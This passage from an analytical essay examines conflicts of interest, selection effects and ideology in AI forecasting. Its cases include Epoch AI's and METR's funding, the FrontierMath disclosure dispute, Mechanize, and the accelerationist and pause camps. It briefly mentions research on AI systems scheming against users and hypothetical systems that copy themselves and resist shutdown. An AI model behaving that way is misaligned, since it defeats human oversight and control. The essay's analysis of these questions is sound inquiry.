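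Forecasting groups become more relevant as AI becomes more important, whether it turns out well or badly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI trends, invests part of its funds in chip and AI shares. Its *Our funding* page explains that any gains would give it more to spend "in scenarios when our work matters most". This is a sensible hedge, but it also gives the organisation a small financial stake in AI doing well. Epoch AI also has a financial reason to be accurate, because it sells research to investors such as Bridgewater and advice to the EU's AI Office, and such clients are unlikely to keep buying from a forecaster who is often wrong.

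Sceptics can make a living from AI falling short of expectations. A columnist with a paid newsletter about the AI bubble keeps subscribers by finding new failures to write about. Others, like LeCun, have a rival approach to promote. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic reasoning, and his case looks stronger whenever neural networks fail.

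Sceptics also face a risk that people who forecast extinction mostly avoid: a new model can prove them wrong within months. A critic who writes that AI cannot do some task may lose readers' trust when it does. This gives critics a reason to be careful, or to retreat to claims that nobody can test, such as that the machine does not "really" understand what it is doing.

### Evaluators and the models they need

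The safety evaluator on the imaginary panel might want a high median because licensing would bring paid testing work. But evaluators also need access to developers' models, preferably before release, and a developer who dislikes an evaluator's forecasts can make that access harder to get.

METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* says that it also cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes had earlier said that METR was open to gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it could not remove.

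METR does accept access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for model use). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided some. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, which reduces the money it has to raise. Barnes listed free access among the reasons METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

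Losing access to a company's unreleased model could harm an evaluator more than losing a donor, because no one else can supply that model. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangements guaranteeing access. METR staff have since contributed to a standard on the independence and access of outside evaluators, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR also continues to help AI companies develop their safety policies, according to the same report, and an evaluator who has helped write a policy has some reason to hope that it works.

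Outsiders can see only part of these relationships. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to known only to a few staff, which apply to information including lab relationships and funding. Some secrecy is unavoidable if developers are to share unreleased models, but readers then have to trust METR's own account of its independence.

Evaluators' dependence on developers for access can distort the evidence even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose four groups test a developer's model, and the developer renews access only for the two that wrote the mildest reports. The next year, the public will read mild reports from those two and hear little from the others. This would backfire if the developer did it too obviously, though, because approval from an evaluator known to be lenient would not reassure the public.

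METR's published findings point in different directions. Its best-known result is that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, and METR describes this work as central to forecasts of when AI will transform the world. But it also ran a randomised trial which found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them. METR's work seems more urgent the more capable AI looks, so the trial's finding was close to a statement against interest.

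*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. It also recommends long-term investment in evaluation outside the labs, and names METR and Epoch AI among the groups already doing some of this work. Donations can free such groups from relying on the labs' money, but they would still need access to the labs' models, and guaranteeing that access would probably take a law or a binding contract.

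### A few large donors

Independence from AI companies often means dependence on philanthropists, and in AI safety there are not many large ones. Epoch AI lists its gifts of $70,000 or more. Of about $50.1 million with a stated amount, roughly $47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is about 96%, and a single grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million of it. (The total leaves out smaller gifts and the fees that clients pay.)

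Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has made reducing catastrophic risk from AI one of its main causes. *Announcing Epoch*, Epoch AI's founding statement, mentions close collaboration with Open Philanthropy and names one of its staff as an adviser. METR has a wider range of supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

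Several of the donors have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Epoch AI and METR. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in the same round. So did Eric Schmidt, whose foundation, Schmidt Sciences, also supports Epoch AI and METR. Schmidt made his fortune running Google, which now owns one of the leading labs. Epoch AI also lists $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund that bets on AI.

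METR's stated bar on donations covers employees of frontier companies but does not mention investors. As written, it would stop an engineer at a lab who holds $50,000 of its shares from donating, but not an outside investor who holds $50 million. It is hard to say which way such a donor would want a forecast to lean. Rapid progress would make the shares more valuable, but someone who mainly wanted that gain would have little reason to fund research into how AI might go wrong. If Anthropic's staff turn their charitable pledges into grants after the listing, a larger part of the field's income will depend on the value of an AI company.

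A donor can influence a field without asking anyone to change a forecast. Suppose two equally good research groups apply for the same money, and one thinks catastrophe is likely while the other thinks it is very unlikely. A donor who wants to prevent catastrophe may reasonably fund the first group, because it will work on prevention. After ten such decisions, most of the full-time researchers will be people who think catastrophe is likely, and a survey of them will reflect the donor's choices as well as the evidence.

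### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Forecasters rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for measuring AI, and these need funding. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and very difficult mathematics problems, with more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch AI did not say that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2%, as shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

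Epoch AI disclosed the funding around the time of the o3 announcement. A contractor then complained online that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's part in the project. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented the group from disclosing it earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch but received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

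However, Epoch AI says that nothing in the contract prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that staff had told only the contributors who asked. The others had no chance to decide whether to help an AI company, and some might have refused.

o3's score came from OpenAI, which stood to gain from a high one, had paid for the test and could see the answers. This does not show that the score was too high, and OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. But most readers who raised their forecasts because of the result in December 2024 could not take OpenAI's role into account, because they did not know the full terms.

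The 50 withheld solutions provide a partial check. If a model does far better on the problems whose answers its developer has seen than on these 50, that access probably helped. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a modest advantage, since a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would get anywhere from about 7 to 18 of them right, depending on luck.

Sevilla accepted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access and name the funders at release. The group still works for the companies it measures. Its funding page lists two projects for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data, and work for Google DeepMind and xAI. Readers of Epoch AI's forecasts can now look up these relationships, which the mathematicians could not do in 2024.

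### The founding of Mechanize

Three months after the apology, Besiroglu announced that he was leaving to start a company. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". All three founders had worked at Epoch AI. They described the market as absurdly large, noting that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Their investors included Nat Friedman, who had also paid for FrontierMath's pilot.

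The reaction was fierce. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu a "traitor". Others asked whether Epoch AI's research had been helping to speed up AI all along. Matthew Barnett had already left the group, but Besiroglu and Ege Erdil planned to stay for about another month. For those weeks, at least, two people at a neutral forecasting organisation had a publicly known financial stake in automation.

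The founders' critics disagreed about how forecasting groups should prevent a repeat. Some wanted the groups to look more closely at applicants' values. These critics thought people had shared information freely with Epoch AI because they believed it would help AI go well, and the founders had used what they learned to make money by speeding AI up. They argued that people would stop sharing if that kept happening. One critic added that optimists can easily find well-paid opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic, which gives even honest people an incentive not to change their minds.

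An Epoch AI employee replied that hiring on this basis was likely to create an intellectual bubble. A group that employs only people who already expect powerful AI soon, and fear it, will tend to produce forecasts that match those views. Such forecasts would be of little use even to the safety community, because nobody could tell whether they came from the evidence or the hiring policy.

Others proposed hiring people with any views but restricting what they do afterwards. Doctors and lawyers accept limits on how they use what they learn at work, and forecasters might similarly promise not to use confidential knowledge to start a company that speeds up AI. Opponents doubted that such a promise would be legal or enforceable, since people cannot forget what they know. They also pointed out that people who think faster AI is good for the world would be the least willing to sign, so a strict enough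 rule about later jobs would still select people by their beliefs.

A narrower rule might avoid most of this. A forecasting group could require its staff to disclose negotiations with investors or another employer when they begin, and to stop working on forecasts that affect the new venture. Optimists and pessimists could both accept that rule, and it would cover the period when the stake can influence published work. It would not satisfy people who object to the company itself.

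Much of the anger seemed to be about which side the founders had chosen. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder of Epoch AI, had earlier left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users. He too was using expertise he had developed at Epoch AI. Sevilla treats both departures as the natural result of employing people who disagree, and says that Epoch AI is neutral on whether AI progress is good.

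One critic in the dispute predicted that Epoch AI would probably find it harder to raise money, because donors worried about AI would see less reason to support it. Sevilla wrote publicly that he had become more sceptical of AI risk and on balance favoured faster development. Coefficient Giving still gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in the month that Mechanize launched, and its largest grant so far came eighteen months later. A donor that gives this much to a group whose director disagrees with it is probably not paying for a particular conclusion.

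### Telling selection from incentive

People who work on AI safety tend to worry about AI more than other computer scientists do. Critics often attribute this to safety researchers' livelihoods, but it could also arise because worried people are more likely to enter the field. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 computer science graduates think AI could well cause a catastrophe, and that half of them go into safety research, along with 2% of the other 800. Then 86% of the field's 116 members would be worried, compared with 20% of all the graduates, even though nobody had changed their mind or been paid to hold a view.

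Selection also affects capability forecasts at the labs, because people who think that today's AI is a dead end rarely apply to build it.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If grants cause the worry, secure funding should make researchers less worried. If selection causes it, a government that wants a balanced panel has to recruit from outside the field. Under either explanation, the 86% is a poor measure of informed opinion. A better figure would be the share of people who were worried after studying the question carefully, including those who then moved on to other work, but nobody keeps a list of them.

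Views that people recorded before they took a job are useful evidence, as with Amodei's 2013 conversation. The founders of Mechanize publicly doubted the standard arguments about AI risk while they were still at Epoch AI. A few weeks before Mechanize launched, one of them said that he expected human-level AI to be 30 to 40 years away, which a founder trying to excite investors would be unlikely to say. The founders therefore probably did not form their opinions because of the company, though their earlier statements cannot show whether running it now makes those opinions harder to give up.

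Researchers could learn more by following the same people as they change jobs. Grant-makers already have the records for a good test, because they know which applicants narrowly won or missed funding. Suppose both groups put the chance of catastrophe at 20% when they applied, and two years later the funded group says 30% while the rejected group still says 20%. Selection cannot explain that difference, but the funded researchers may have learned something alarming in their work. The test should therefore also follow those who later move to jobs unrelated to AI. If their estimates fall back to 20%, the job was probably responsible for the increase.

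Sevilla's change of mind is one case of this kind. He co-founded Epoch AI partly to learn about AI risk and became less worried about it, although almost all of the group's donations came from a grant-maker concerned about it. His funding cannot easily explain the change. His contact with AI companies and investors might explain it, or he may have followed the evidence.

Colleagues disagree more than they would if salaries dictated their forecasts, which also suggests that employers do not determine what their staff believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

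Surveys also have a selection problem when experts can nominate themselves. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe, meaning something like more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody took extra precautions. People who already worry about AI have more reason to volunteer for three rounds of questions about its dangers, and the paper identifies self-nomination as a limitation.

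The margin of error, from 16.9% to 26.4%, indicates how much the average might change with another group of experts recruited in the same way. It does not account for recruitment that favours worried people, because another group recruited that way would lean in the same direction.

In the study's statement on competing interests, the researchers acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, but argue that anonymity and averaging limit the effect of any individual's interest. Averaging does limit one person's influence, since adding 50 points to one answer moves the average of 272 people by less than a fifth of a point. But if every panellist adds five points, the average also rises by five. Anonymity also prevents readers from checking whether lab employees answered differently from academics. The researchers could have kept the answers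 anonymous and still published separate averages for each type of employer, and for invited and self-nominated experts.

### Reputation as a stake

Forecasters with no grant or employer to please may still want to be noticed. Economists have studied this motive in people who predict growth and inflation. *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose pay depends partly on their accuracy and partly on the publicity their employer gets when their forecast proves the most accurate.

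This changes what people publish. In a simple example, ten economists all believe that growth next year has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. Those who publish the right figure share publicity worth $100,000. If all ten say 2%, each can expect $6,000, a tenth of the prize multiplied by the 60% chance of winning it. An economist who switches to 3% has only a 20% chance of being right but would not have to share, and so can expect $20,000. Others then have a reason to switch too.

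The switching stops when six economists forecast 2%, two forecast 1% and two forecast 3%. Each can then expect $10,000, and nobody can expect more by switching. The economists seem to disagree in their published forecasts, although they all believe the same thing. In the model, those whose pay depends most on publicity make the forecasts furthest from the consensus.

Laster and colleagues tested the idea on twenty years of US economic output forecasts from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. The average forecast was more accurate than those of almost all individual forecasters, yet many forecasters regularly published figures far from it. How far they strayed depended on the industry they worked in, as the model predicts. Laster and colleagues could not observe what the forecasters believed, so some of the outlying figures may have been sincere.

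The wish to look competent can also push a forecaster towards the consensus. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compared the two pressures in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006). In one of their models, an audience judges how well informed a forecaster is by comparing the forecast with what later happens. Suppose everyone expects human-level AI in 2040, but a forecaster's own research points to 2030. If the forecaster gives both dates equal weight, the honest forecast is 2035. An audience that takes this forecast as honest will infer that the research pointed to 2030.

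But the forecaster thinks 2035 is the most likely date, and so would look best informed if the audience believed the research had pointed to 2035. To give that impression, the forecaster has to say 2037 or 2038, about halfway between 2035 and everyone else's 2040. A sensible audience will expect this and adjust for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then no longer gain from moving their forecasts toward the consensus, but that their forecasts become vaguer because the audience can't trust the exact number. The forecaster can convey little more than "sooner than most people think".

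In their other model, forecasters compete in a contest that only the most accurate can win. Most rivals' forecasts will be close to 2040, so our forecaster has a better chance of winning alone with a date somewhat earlier than an honest forecast of 2035. The same person with the same evidence might therefore give a date after 2035 when advising a ministry and before 2035 when competing for attention.

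Both pressures probably affect forecasts about AI. A little-known researcher who names an early year for human-level AI will be famous if the forecast comes true and may soon be forgotten if it doesn't, while an established professor has more to lose from an embarrassing miss. The incentive to stand out is even stronger for risk forecasts, because someone who predicts extinction, or ridicules the idea, gets attention immediately, whereas a forecaster in the economists' models has to be right to win the prize.

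Averaging many forecasts helps when some forecasters exaggerate upwards and others downwards, as it did with the Blue Chip economists, but not when the forecasters share a stake or all joined the field for the same reason.

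## Ideological commitments of accelerationists and pause advocates

Some forecasters have no salary or grant that depends on their views about AI, but changing their minds would mean giving up a cause. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Pause advocates want governments to halt work on the most powerful systems until someone knows how to make them safe. People in both camps make forecasts, and they often dismiss the other side's forecasts because of its beliefs.

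### What accelerationists believe

The best-known accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He argues that everything good depends on economic growth, and that only technology can keep growth going, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. In his view, intelligence drives technology, so artificial intelligence should speed up progress on every other problem. He expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes. He therefore believes that any slowdown will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

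Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk", along with sustainability and tech ethics, among the names of what he considers a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. The political scientist Henry Farrell reads the manifesto as a religious creed and counted 113 uses of "we believe" in it (*The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, 2023). Andreessen had discussed the argument for extinction risk a few months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his investment firm, a16z. He divided supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear AI, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. He wrote that questioning their motives was not enough and that their arguments deserved an answer, but he then questioned the Baptists' motives on the grounds that they could not say what would prove them wrong.

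Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement with a similar aim. Its name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that has supplied many AI safety researchers and donors. One of its founders, who uses the name Beff Jezos, recalled in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) that "we decided to troll them a bit". The movement also has a serious argument, which Beff Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, set out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022):

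1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy. Life is one such arrangement, and intelligence helps living things do it better.
2. Competition between companies works in a similar way, by moving resources to whoever uses them best.
3. A civilisation is too complex for any regulator to predict. Rules also reduce variety, which a society needs in order to adapt.
4. People should therefore leave markets to discover what a new technology is good for, and should help the process along.

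The argument is weakest where it moves from what physics favours to what people should want. One reader of the *Notes* compared this move to a doctor refusing to treat cancer because the patient's body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

The two texts also differ on humanity's future. Andreessen calls technology pro-human and thinks people will always be its masters. The founders of e/acc have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them hope intelligence will move into machines so it can spread through space. A forecast that AI will replace humanity would contradict Andreessen's view, but some members of e/acc might welcome it.

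### What pause advocates believe

PauseAI is an international campaign with a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. In a fundraising document, PauseAI US (2024) commits the movement to the view that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, poses an existential risk, and that pausing frontier development is the only sensible response. The campaign would leave almost all other AI alone. On its website, PauseAI describes most of its members as techno-optimists, many of whom work in AI development and found the danger hard to accept.

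The campaign acknowledges that experts disagree. In one flyer, it names Yann LeCun as a dissenter but argues that ignoring so grave a warning would still be reckless. This argument requires only a modest probability of disaster.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied the problem for over two decades, is far more certain. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want an international ban on building one. They are much less confident about when superintelligence might arrive.

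Someone can join a pause campaign without holding either forecast. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI organiser estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. Volunteers still focus their message to politicians on extinction, so the campaign's public forecast may be more alarming than its average member's.

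### What each camp needs forecasts to say

The two positions can be compared by counting lives, since Andreessen claims that delaying AI causes deaths. Suppose faster AI would save a million lives a year, so that a five-year pause would result in five million deaths, but the pause would also halve the chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive. The pause would then save an average of 4.8 million lives if that chance is 0.12%, slightly fewer than the five million lost, and 800 million if it is 20%.

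Both percentages come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They are the median forecasts of a sceptical group and a worried group for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, a category that also includes the collapse of civilisation. So two people who care equally about human life could disagree about a pause just because their forecasts differ.

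A pause advocate also needs to believe that a pause would reduce the risk. Someone could accept a 20% chance of disaster and still oppose a pause, for example because less careful developers might ignore it. The founders of e/acc argue that attempts at central control fail in general, so they can reject a pause without estimating the chance of disaster.

Both camps expect AI to become extremely capable. Andreessen looks forward to an "intelligence takeoff", and a forecast that progress will stall would make both his hopes and PauseAI's fears look premature. The camps' interests diverge when a forecast can trigger a rule. On the imaginary panel, where a median forecast of 25% triggers licensing, the campaigner has a reason to answer above 25% and an accelerationist would have a reason to answer below it, even if both privately expected AI to automate its own research within three years.

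### Whether a belief can be a conflict of interest

A high forecast helps a campaigner's cause, but it is less clear that it benefits the campaigner personally. Medical researchers have argued for years about whether conflict-of-interest rules should cover commitment to a cause as well as money. Their main example is the expert panels that write treatment guidelines.

*The vexing problem of guidelines and conflict of interest* (Guyatt, Akl and colleagues, 2010) proposed treating intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* (2023) describes an intellectual conflict as arising from academic work that may attach someone to a point of view and unduly affect their judgment of a particular recommendation. For example, a panellist who ran a drug trial may have to decide how much weight the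 trial deserves, and pride in their own work can distort that decision as a fee can. On this view, a panel that restricts members who took fees should also restrict the member who ran the trial.

The American College of Chest Physicians applied the idea when it wrote guidelines on drugs that prevent blood clots. In *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, Akl and colleagues examined disclosures from 102 panellists covering 431 recommendations. They found that 37 panellists (36%) had a serious intellectual conflict but no serious financial one on at least one recommendation.

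Guyatt has called such conflicts "completely ubiquitous", according to Healthy Debate (2012), a Canadian health policy magazine. But by the panel's own figures, at least half of the panellists disclosed no serious intellectual conflict, and only 63 of the recommendations had a panellist with a serious intellectual conflict and no serious financial one. The figures don't show whether restricting panellists with intellectual conflicts improved the guidelines.

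Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that this approach makes a useful concept too broad. They accept that beliefs influence research, but think conflicts of interest have features that beliefs lack:

1. A person can in theory get rid of a conflict of interest. A scientist can sell shares, but cannot sell her training or her convictions.
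2. A conflict pushes in a consistent direction. Research that a company sponsors tends to favour the company, whereas scientists who want fame can find it on either side of a question.
3. A conflict can spread far beyond one person. A tobacco company can pay for a whole body of research, while a scientist's own beliefs mostly affect that scientist's work.

Bero and Grundy conclude that beliefs should be treated differently from financial interests. If everything counts as a conflict, conflicts seem unavoidable and institutions stop trying to remove the avoidable ones. Companies can also use the broad definition against their critics. In a 2005 Scottish case brought by a smoker against Imperial Tobacco, the judge considered the company's paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy also cite an analysis of experts whom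 the US Food and Drug Administration kept off advisory committees for intellectual conflicts. Every exclusion was followed by a decision that favored industry, and the agency never excluded anyone for supporting a product.

Guyatt's side can reasonably reply to the first point that a bias does not become smaller because nobody can remove it. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* quotes a report saying that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory are likely to resist evidence against the whole field. Bero and Grundy could answer that removing people is still the wrong remedy, because their replacements will have beliefs too. They would instead ask panellists to write down how their background might affect their judgment, and then choose a panel with opposing views.

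The second point is weaker when someone has already taken a public position. It is easy to predict which way a pause campaigner will lean, even though there is no way to predict in general how ambition will bias a scientist.

Neither side has strong evidence about how much these conflicts matter. *Understanding “interests”* (2025), a historical review, reports growing evidence that non-financial interests can cause problems, but says researchers have studied them less than financial ones. Even for conflicts in general, the effect on guidelines is uncertain. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a 2020 review linked conflicts to a 26% increase in favourable recommendations, with a margin of error from a 7% decrease to a 69% increase.

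Grundy and Guyatt later co-wrote *Managing conflicts of interest in the development of health guidelines* (2021) with Traversy, Barnieh and colleagues. The paper accepts that a conflict can be non-financial but warns against counting every interest as one. It suggests asking whether a reasonable person would expect the interest to unduly influence the panellist's judgment. It also compares a guideline panel to a judge in a dispute over a building contract, who hears from engineers but does not need to be an engineer.

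Bero and Grundy's three criteria give surprising results when applied to AI. Shares in a lab are easy to sell, but it's unclear whether they push a forecast up or down. A senior post in a pause campaign meets all three criteria better, because the holder can resign, the direction of its influence is obvious, and the campaign spreads one view widely. The belief that AI is dangerous fails the first criterion because a person can't give it up the way they can resign from a post.

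Guyatt's narrower idea of intellectual conflict also applies to forecasters who aren't committed to a cause. Someone who has published a famous forecast has such a conflict when a panel asks whether the forecast's method was sound, whatever they think about pausing AI development.

### When the belief comes from the forecast

A campaigner may want a pause because she studied the evidence and concluded that the risk was high. In that case, a panel that excludes her for wanting a pause is excluding her for her conclusion, without evidence that anything distorted her judgment.

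Such a rule can bias a panel even when it applies equally to both sides. Suppose 100 experts study the evidence without bias, and 20 of them put the risk at 30% while the other 80 put it at 2%. The average is 7.6%. Experts who see a higher risk have more reason to speak out, so suppose 15 of the first group publicly call for a pause and only four of the second publicly oppose one. If the panel bars all 19, the average of the remaining experts falls to 3.7%, about half the original estimate, even though none of the excluded experts was biased.

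Someone who reached a view honestly can still become attached to it later. A pause campaigner who changes her mind has to tell colleagues, friends and donors that she frightened them for no good reason. She may also lose her place in the group and the sense that her work matters more than almost anything else. An accelerationist who came to fear AI would have to admit that he had called a sensible precaution murder. Former allies may also condemn people who change their minds, as when the head of PauseAI US called one of Mechanize's founders a traitor.

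Forecasts have become a sign of which side someone is on. *Varieties of doom*, written by someone who used to put the chance of doom at 12%, complains that people at some point decided that any figure over 10% makes someone a "doomer". Because of that label, a small correction from 12% to 8% can look like changing sides.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that technical beliefs correlate with views on how fast to build AI. He asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. That statement averaged 3.4 among those who thought we should soon build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, though not as fast as possible, and 1.8 among those who thought we should never build it.

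This correlation could arise because people who think an off switch will work have less reason to want delay, or because people who want fast progress have a reason to trust the off switch. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety, which may mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people are more likely to learn them. The sample was small and somewhat skewed. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field belonged to.

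Critics can mistake shared belief for coordination, because people who already fear extinction from AI would rush to share an insider's warning whether or not anyone had organised them. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the researcher Parker Thayer noticed that "AI doomers" had spread Coxon's warning within minutes. Thayer took this to be the start of a sophisticated publicity operation, and Elon Musk called it a "psy op".

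### Tests of openness to evidence

In his essay for a16z, Andreessen asked pause advocates what would falsify their hypothesis. The question is fair, because forecasters who answer it in advance will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. It also applies to Andreessen, whose manifesto names no discovery about AI that would persuade him to slow down.

A good answer has to cover both possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that, by 2030, evaluators will find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and says this would raise her estimate to 30%. Her estimate should then fall to about 13% if they don't find one, because the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the 20% she started with. If she says she would stay at 20%, she is failing to count the absence of such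 a system as evidence.

It also matters whether people keep these promises. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of 284 political and economic experts that ran for about two decades. He asked some of them in advance how likely various events were if their own theory was right, and if a rival theory was right. Their answers let him work out how much each result ought to change their minds. The experts whose predictions failed changed their minds less than their own answers required. Many said they had almost been right, or that only the timing was off.

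Tetlock also divided the experts by how they thought, into "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and were readier to doubt themselves. Hedgehogs made less accurate forecasts, particularly when they looked far ahead in their own field, and were more reluctant to change their minds after a failure. The experts' beliefs made little difference to their accuracy, with optimists doing about as well as pessimists and the left about as well as the right.

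Tetlock's result is a reason to worry about single-idea forecasters in both camps. The physics of e/acc is one big idea, and so is MIRI's claim that any superintelligence built with present methods would be fatal. But the result does not justify discounting everyone who wants a pause, because a campaigner can think like a fox. Hedgehogs also sometimes foresaw dramatic changes that foxes missed, though they raised many false alarms. Someone worried about extinction might accept those false alarms when deciding what to prepare for, but the false alarms still make the probabilities less accurate.

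Another check is to compare a forecaster's record on AI with their record on unrelated subjects. Suppose that when a pause advocate gives events a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time in elections but only 45% of the time in AI. Something about AI is then pushing the forecasts up. It could be the advocate's commitment to a pause, or AI could just be harder to predict. A good record on elections alone is weaker evidence, since people may reason well about everything except the subject they care about most.

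### A proposal to reconsider in 2028

In mid-2025, a writer known as Val posted *Consider chilling out in 2028* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI discuss it. Val asked the community to pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. He had belonged to the community since 2011 and thought it had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. He compared its sense of danger to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually repeats. He suspected that some members were projecting old emotional pain onto the future, and wanted them to agree in advance on a date to check.

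The proposal invites members to risk being wrong in public, and it gives them a respectable occasion to change their minds together, which makes doing so easier for each of them. But readers found two serious problems with it. One replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that the 2028 date made no sense for about 80% of the registered predictions. Another pointed out that slow progress would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but not much evidence about how dangerous it will be.

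Val replied that he cared less about dates than about whether distress was driving the alarm, and he asked readers what they could observe by 2028 that would settle that question. Most answers were about the speed of progress, but one reader described changing his mind. In the mid-2000s he had expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045. He moved away from that forecast by about 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT existed, returned to it when such systems appeared, and said he would move away again if AI was still stalled in 2035. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had not simply become more alarmed over time either, since he reported that his expected date had moved about a year later.

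The condition Val set is already unlikely to hold, because in September 2026 the heads of the leading labs called for a slowdown, which was not part of the debate in mid-2025. But rapid progress without a catastrophe would not settle the argument, since both Andreessen and many pause advocates expected it for these years. A better test would be a question on which the two sides disagree, such as whether increasingly capable systems resist shutdown in realistic trials.

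Val's psychological explanation is harder to test, and he acknowledged that someone sure of the case for AI risk could reasonably ignore it. Andreessen similarly attributes his opponents' views to resentment, bitterness and rage. Treating either explanation as evidence that AI is safe would be the genetic fallacy.

### Sceptics and worried experts in the same room

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such results in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate a question together. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

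At the start, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the worried. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they remained so far apart.

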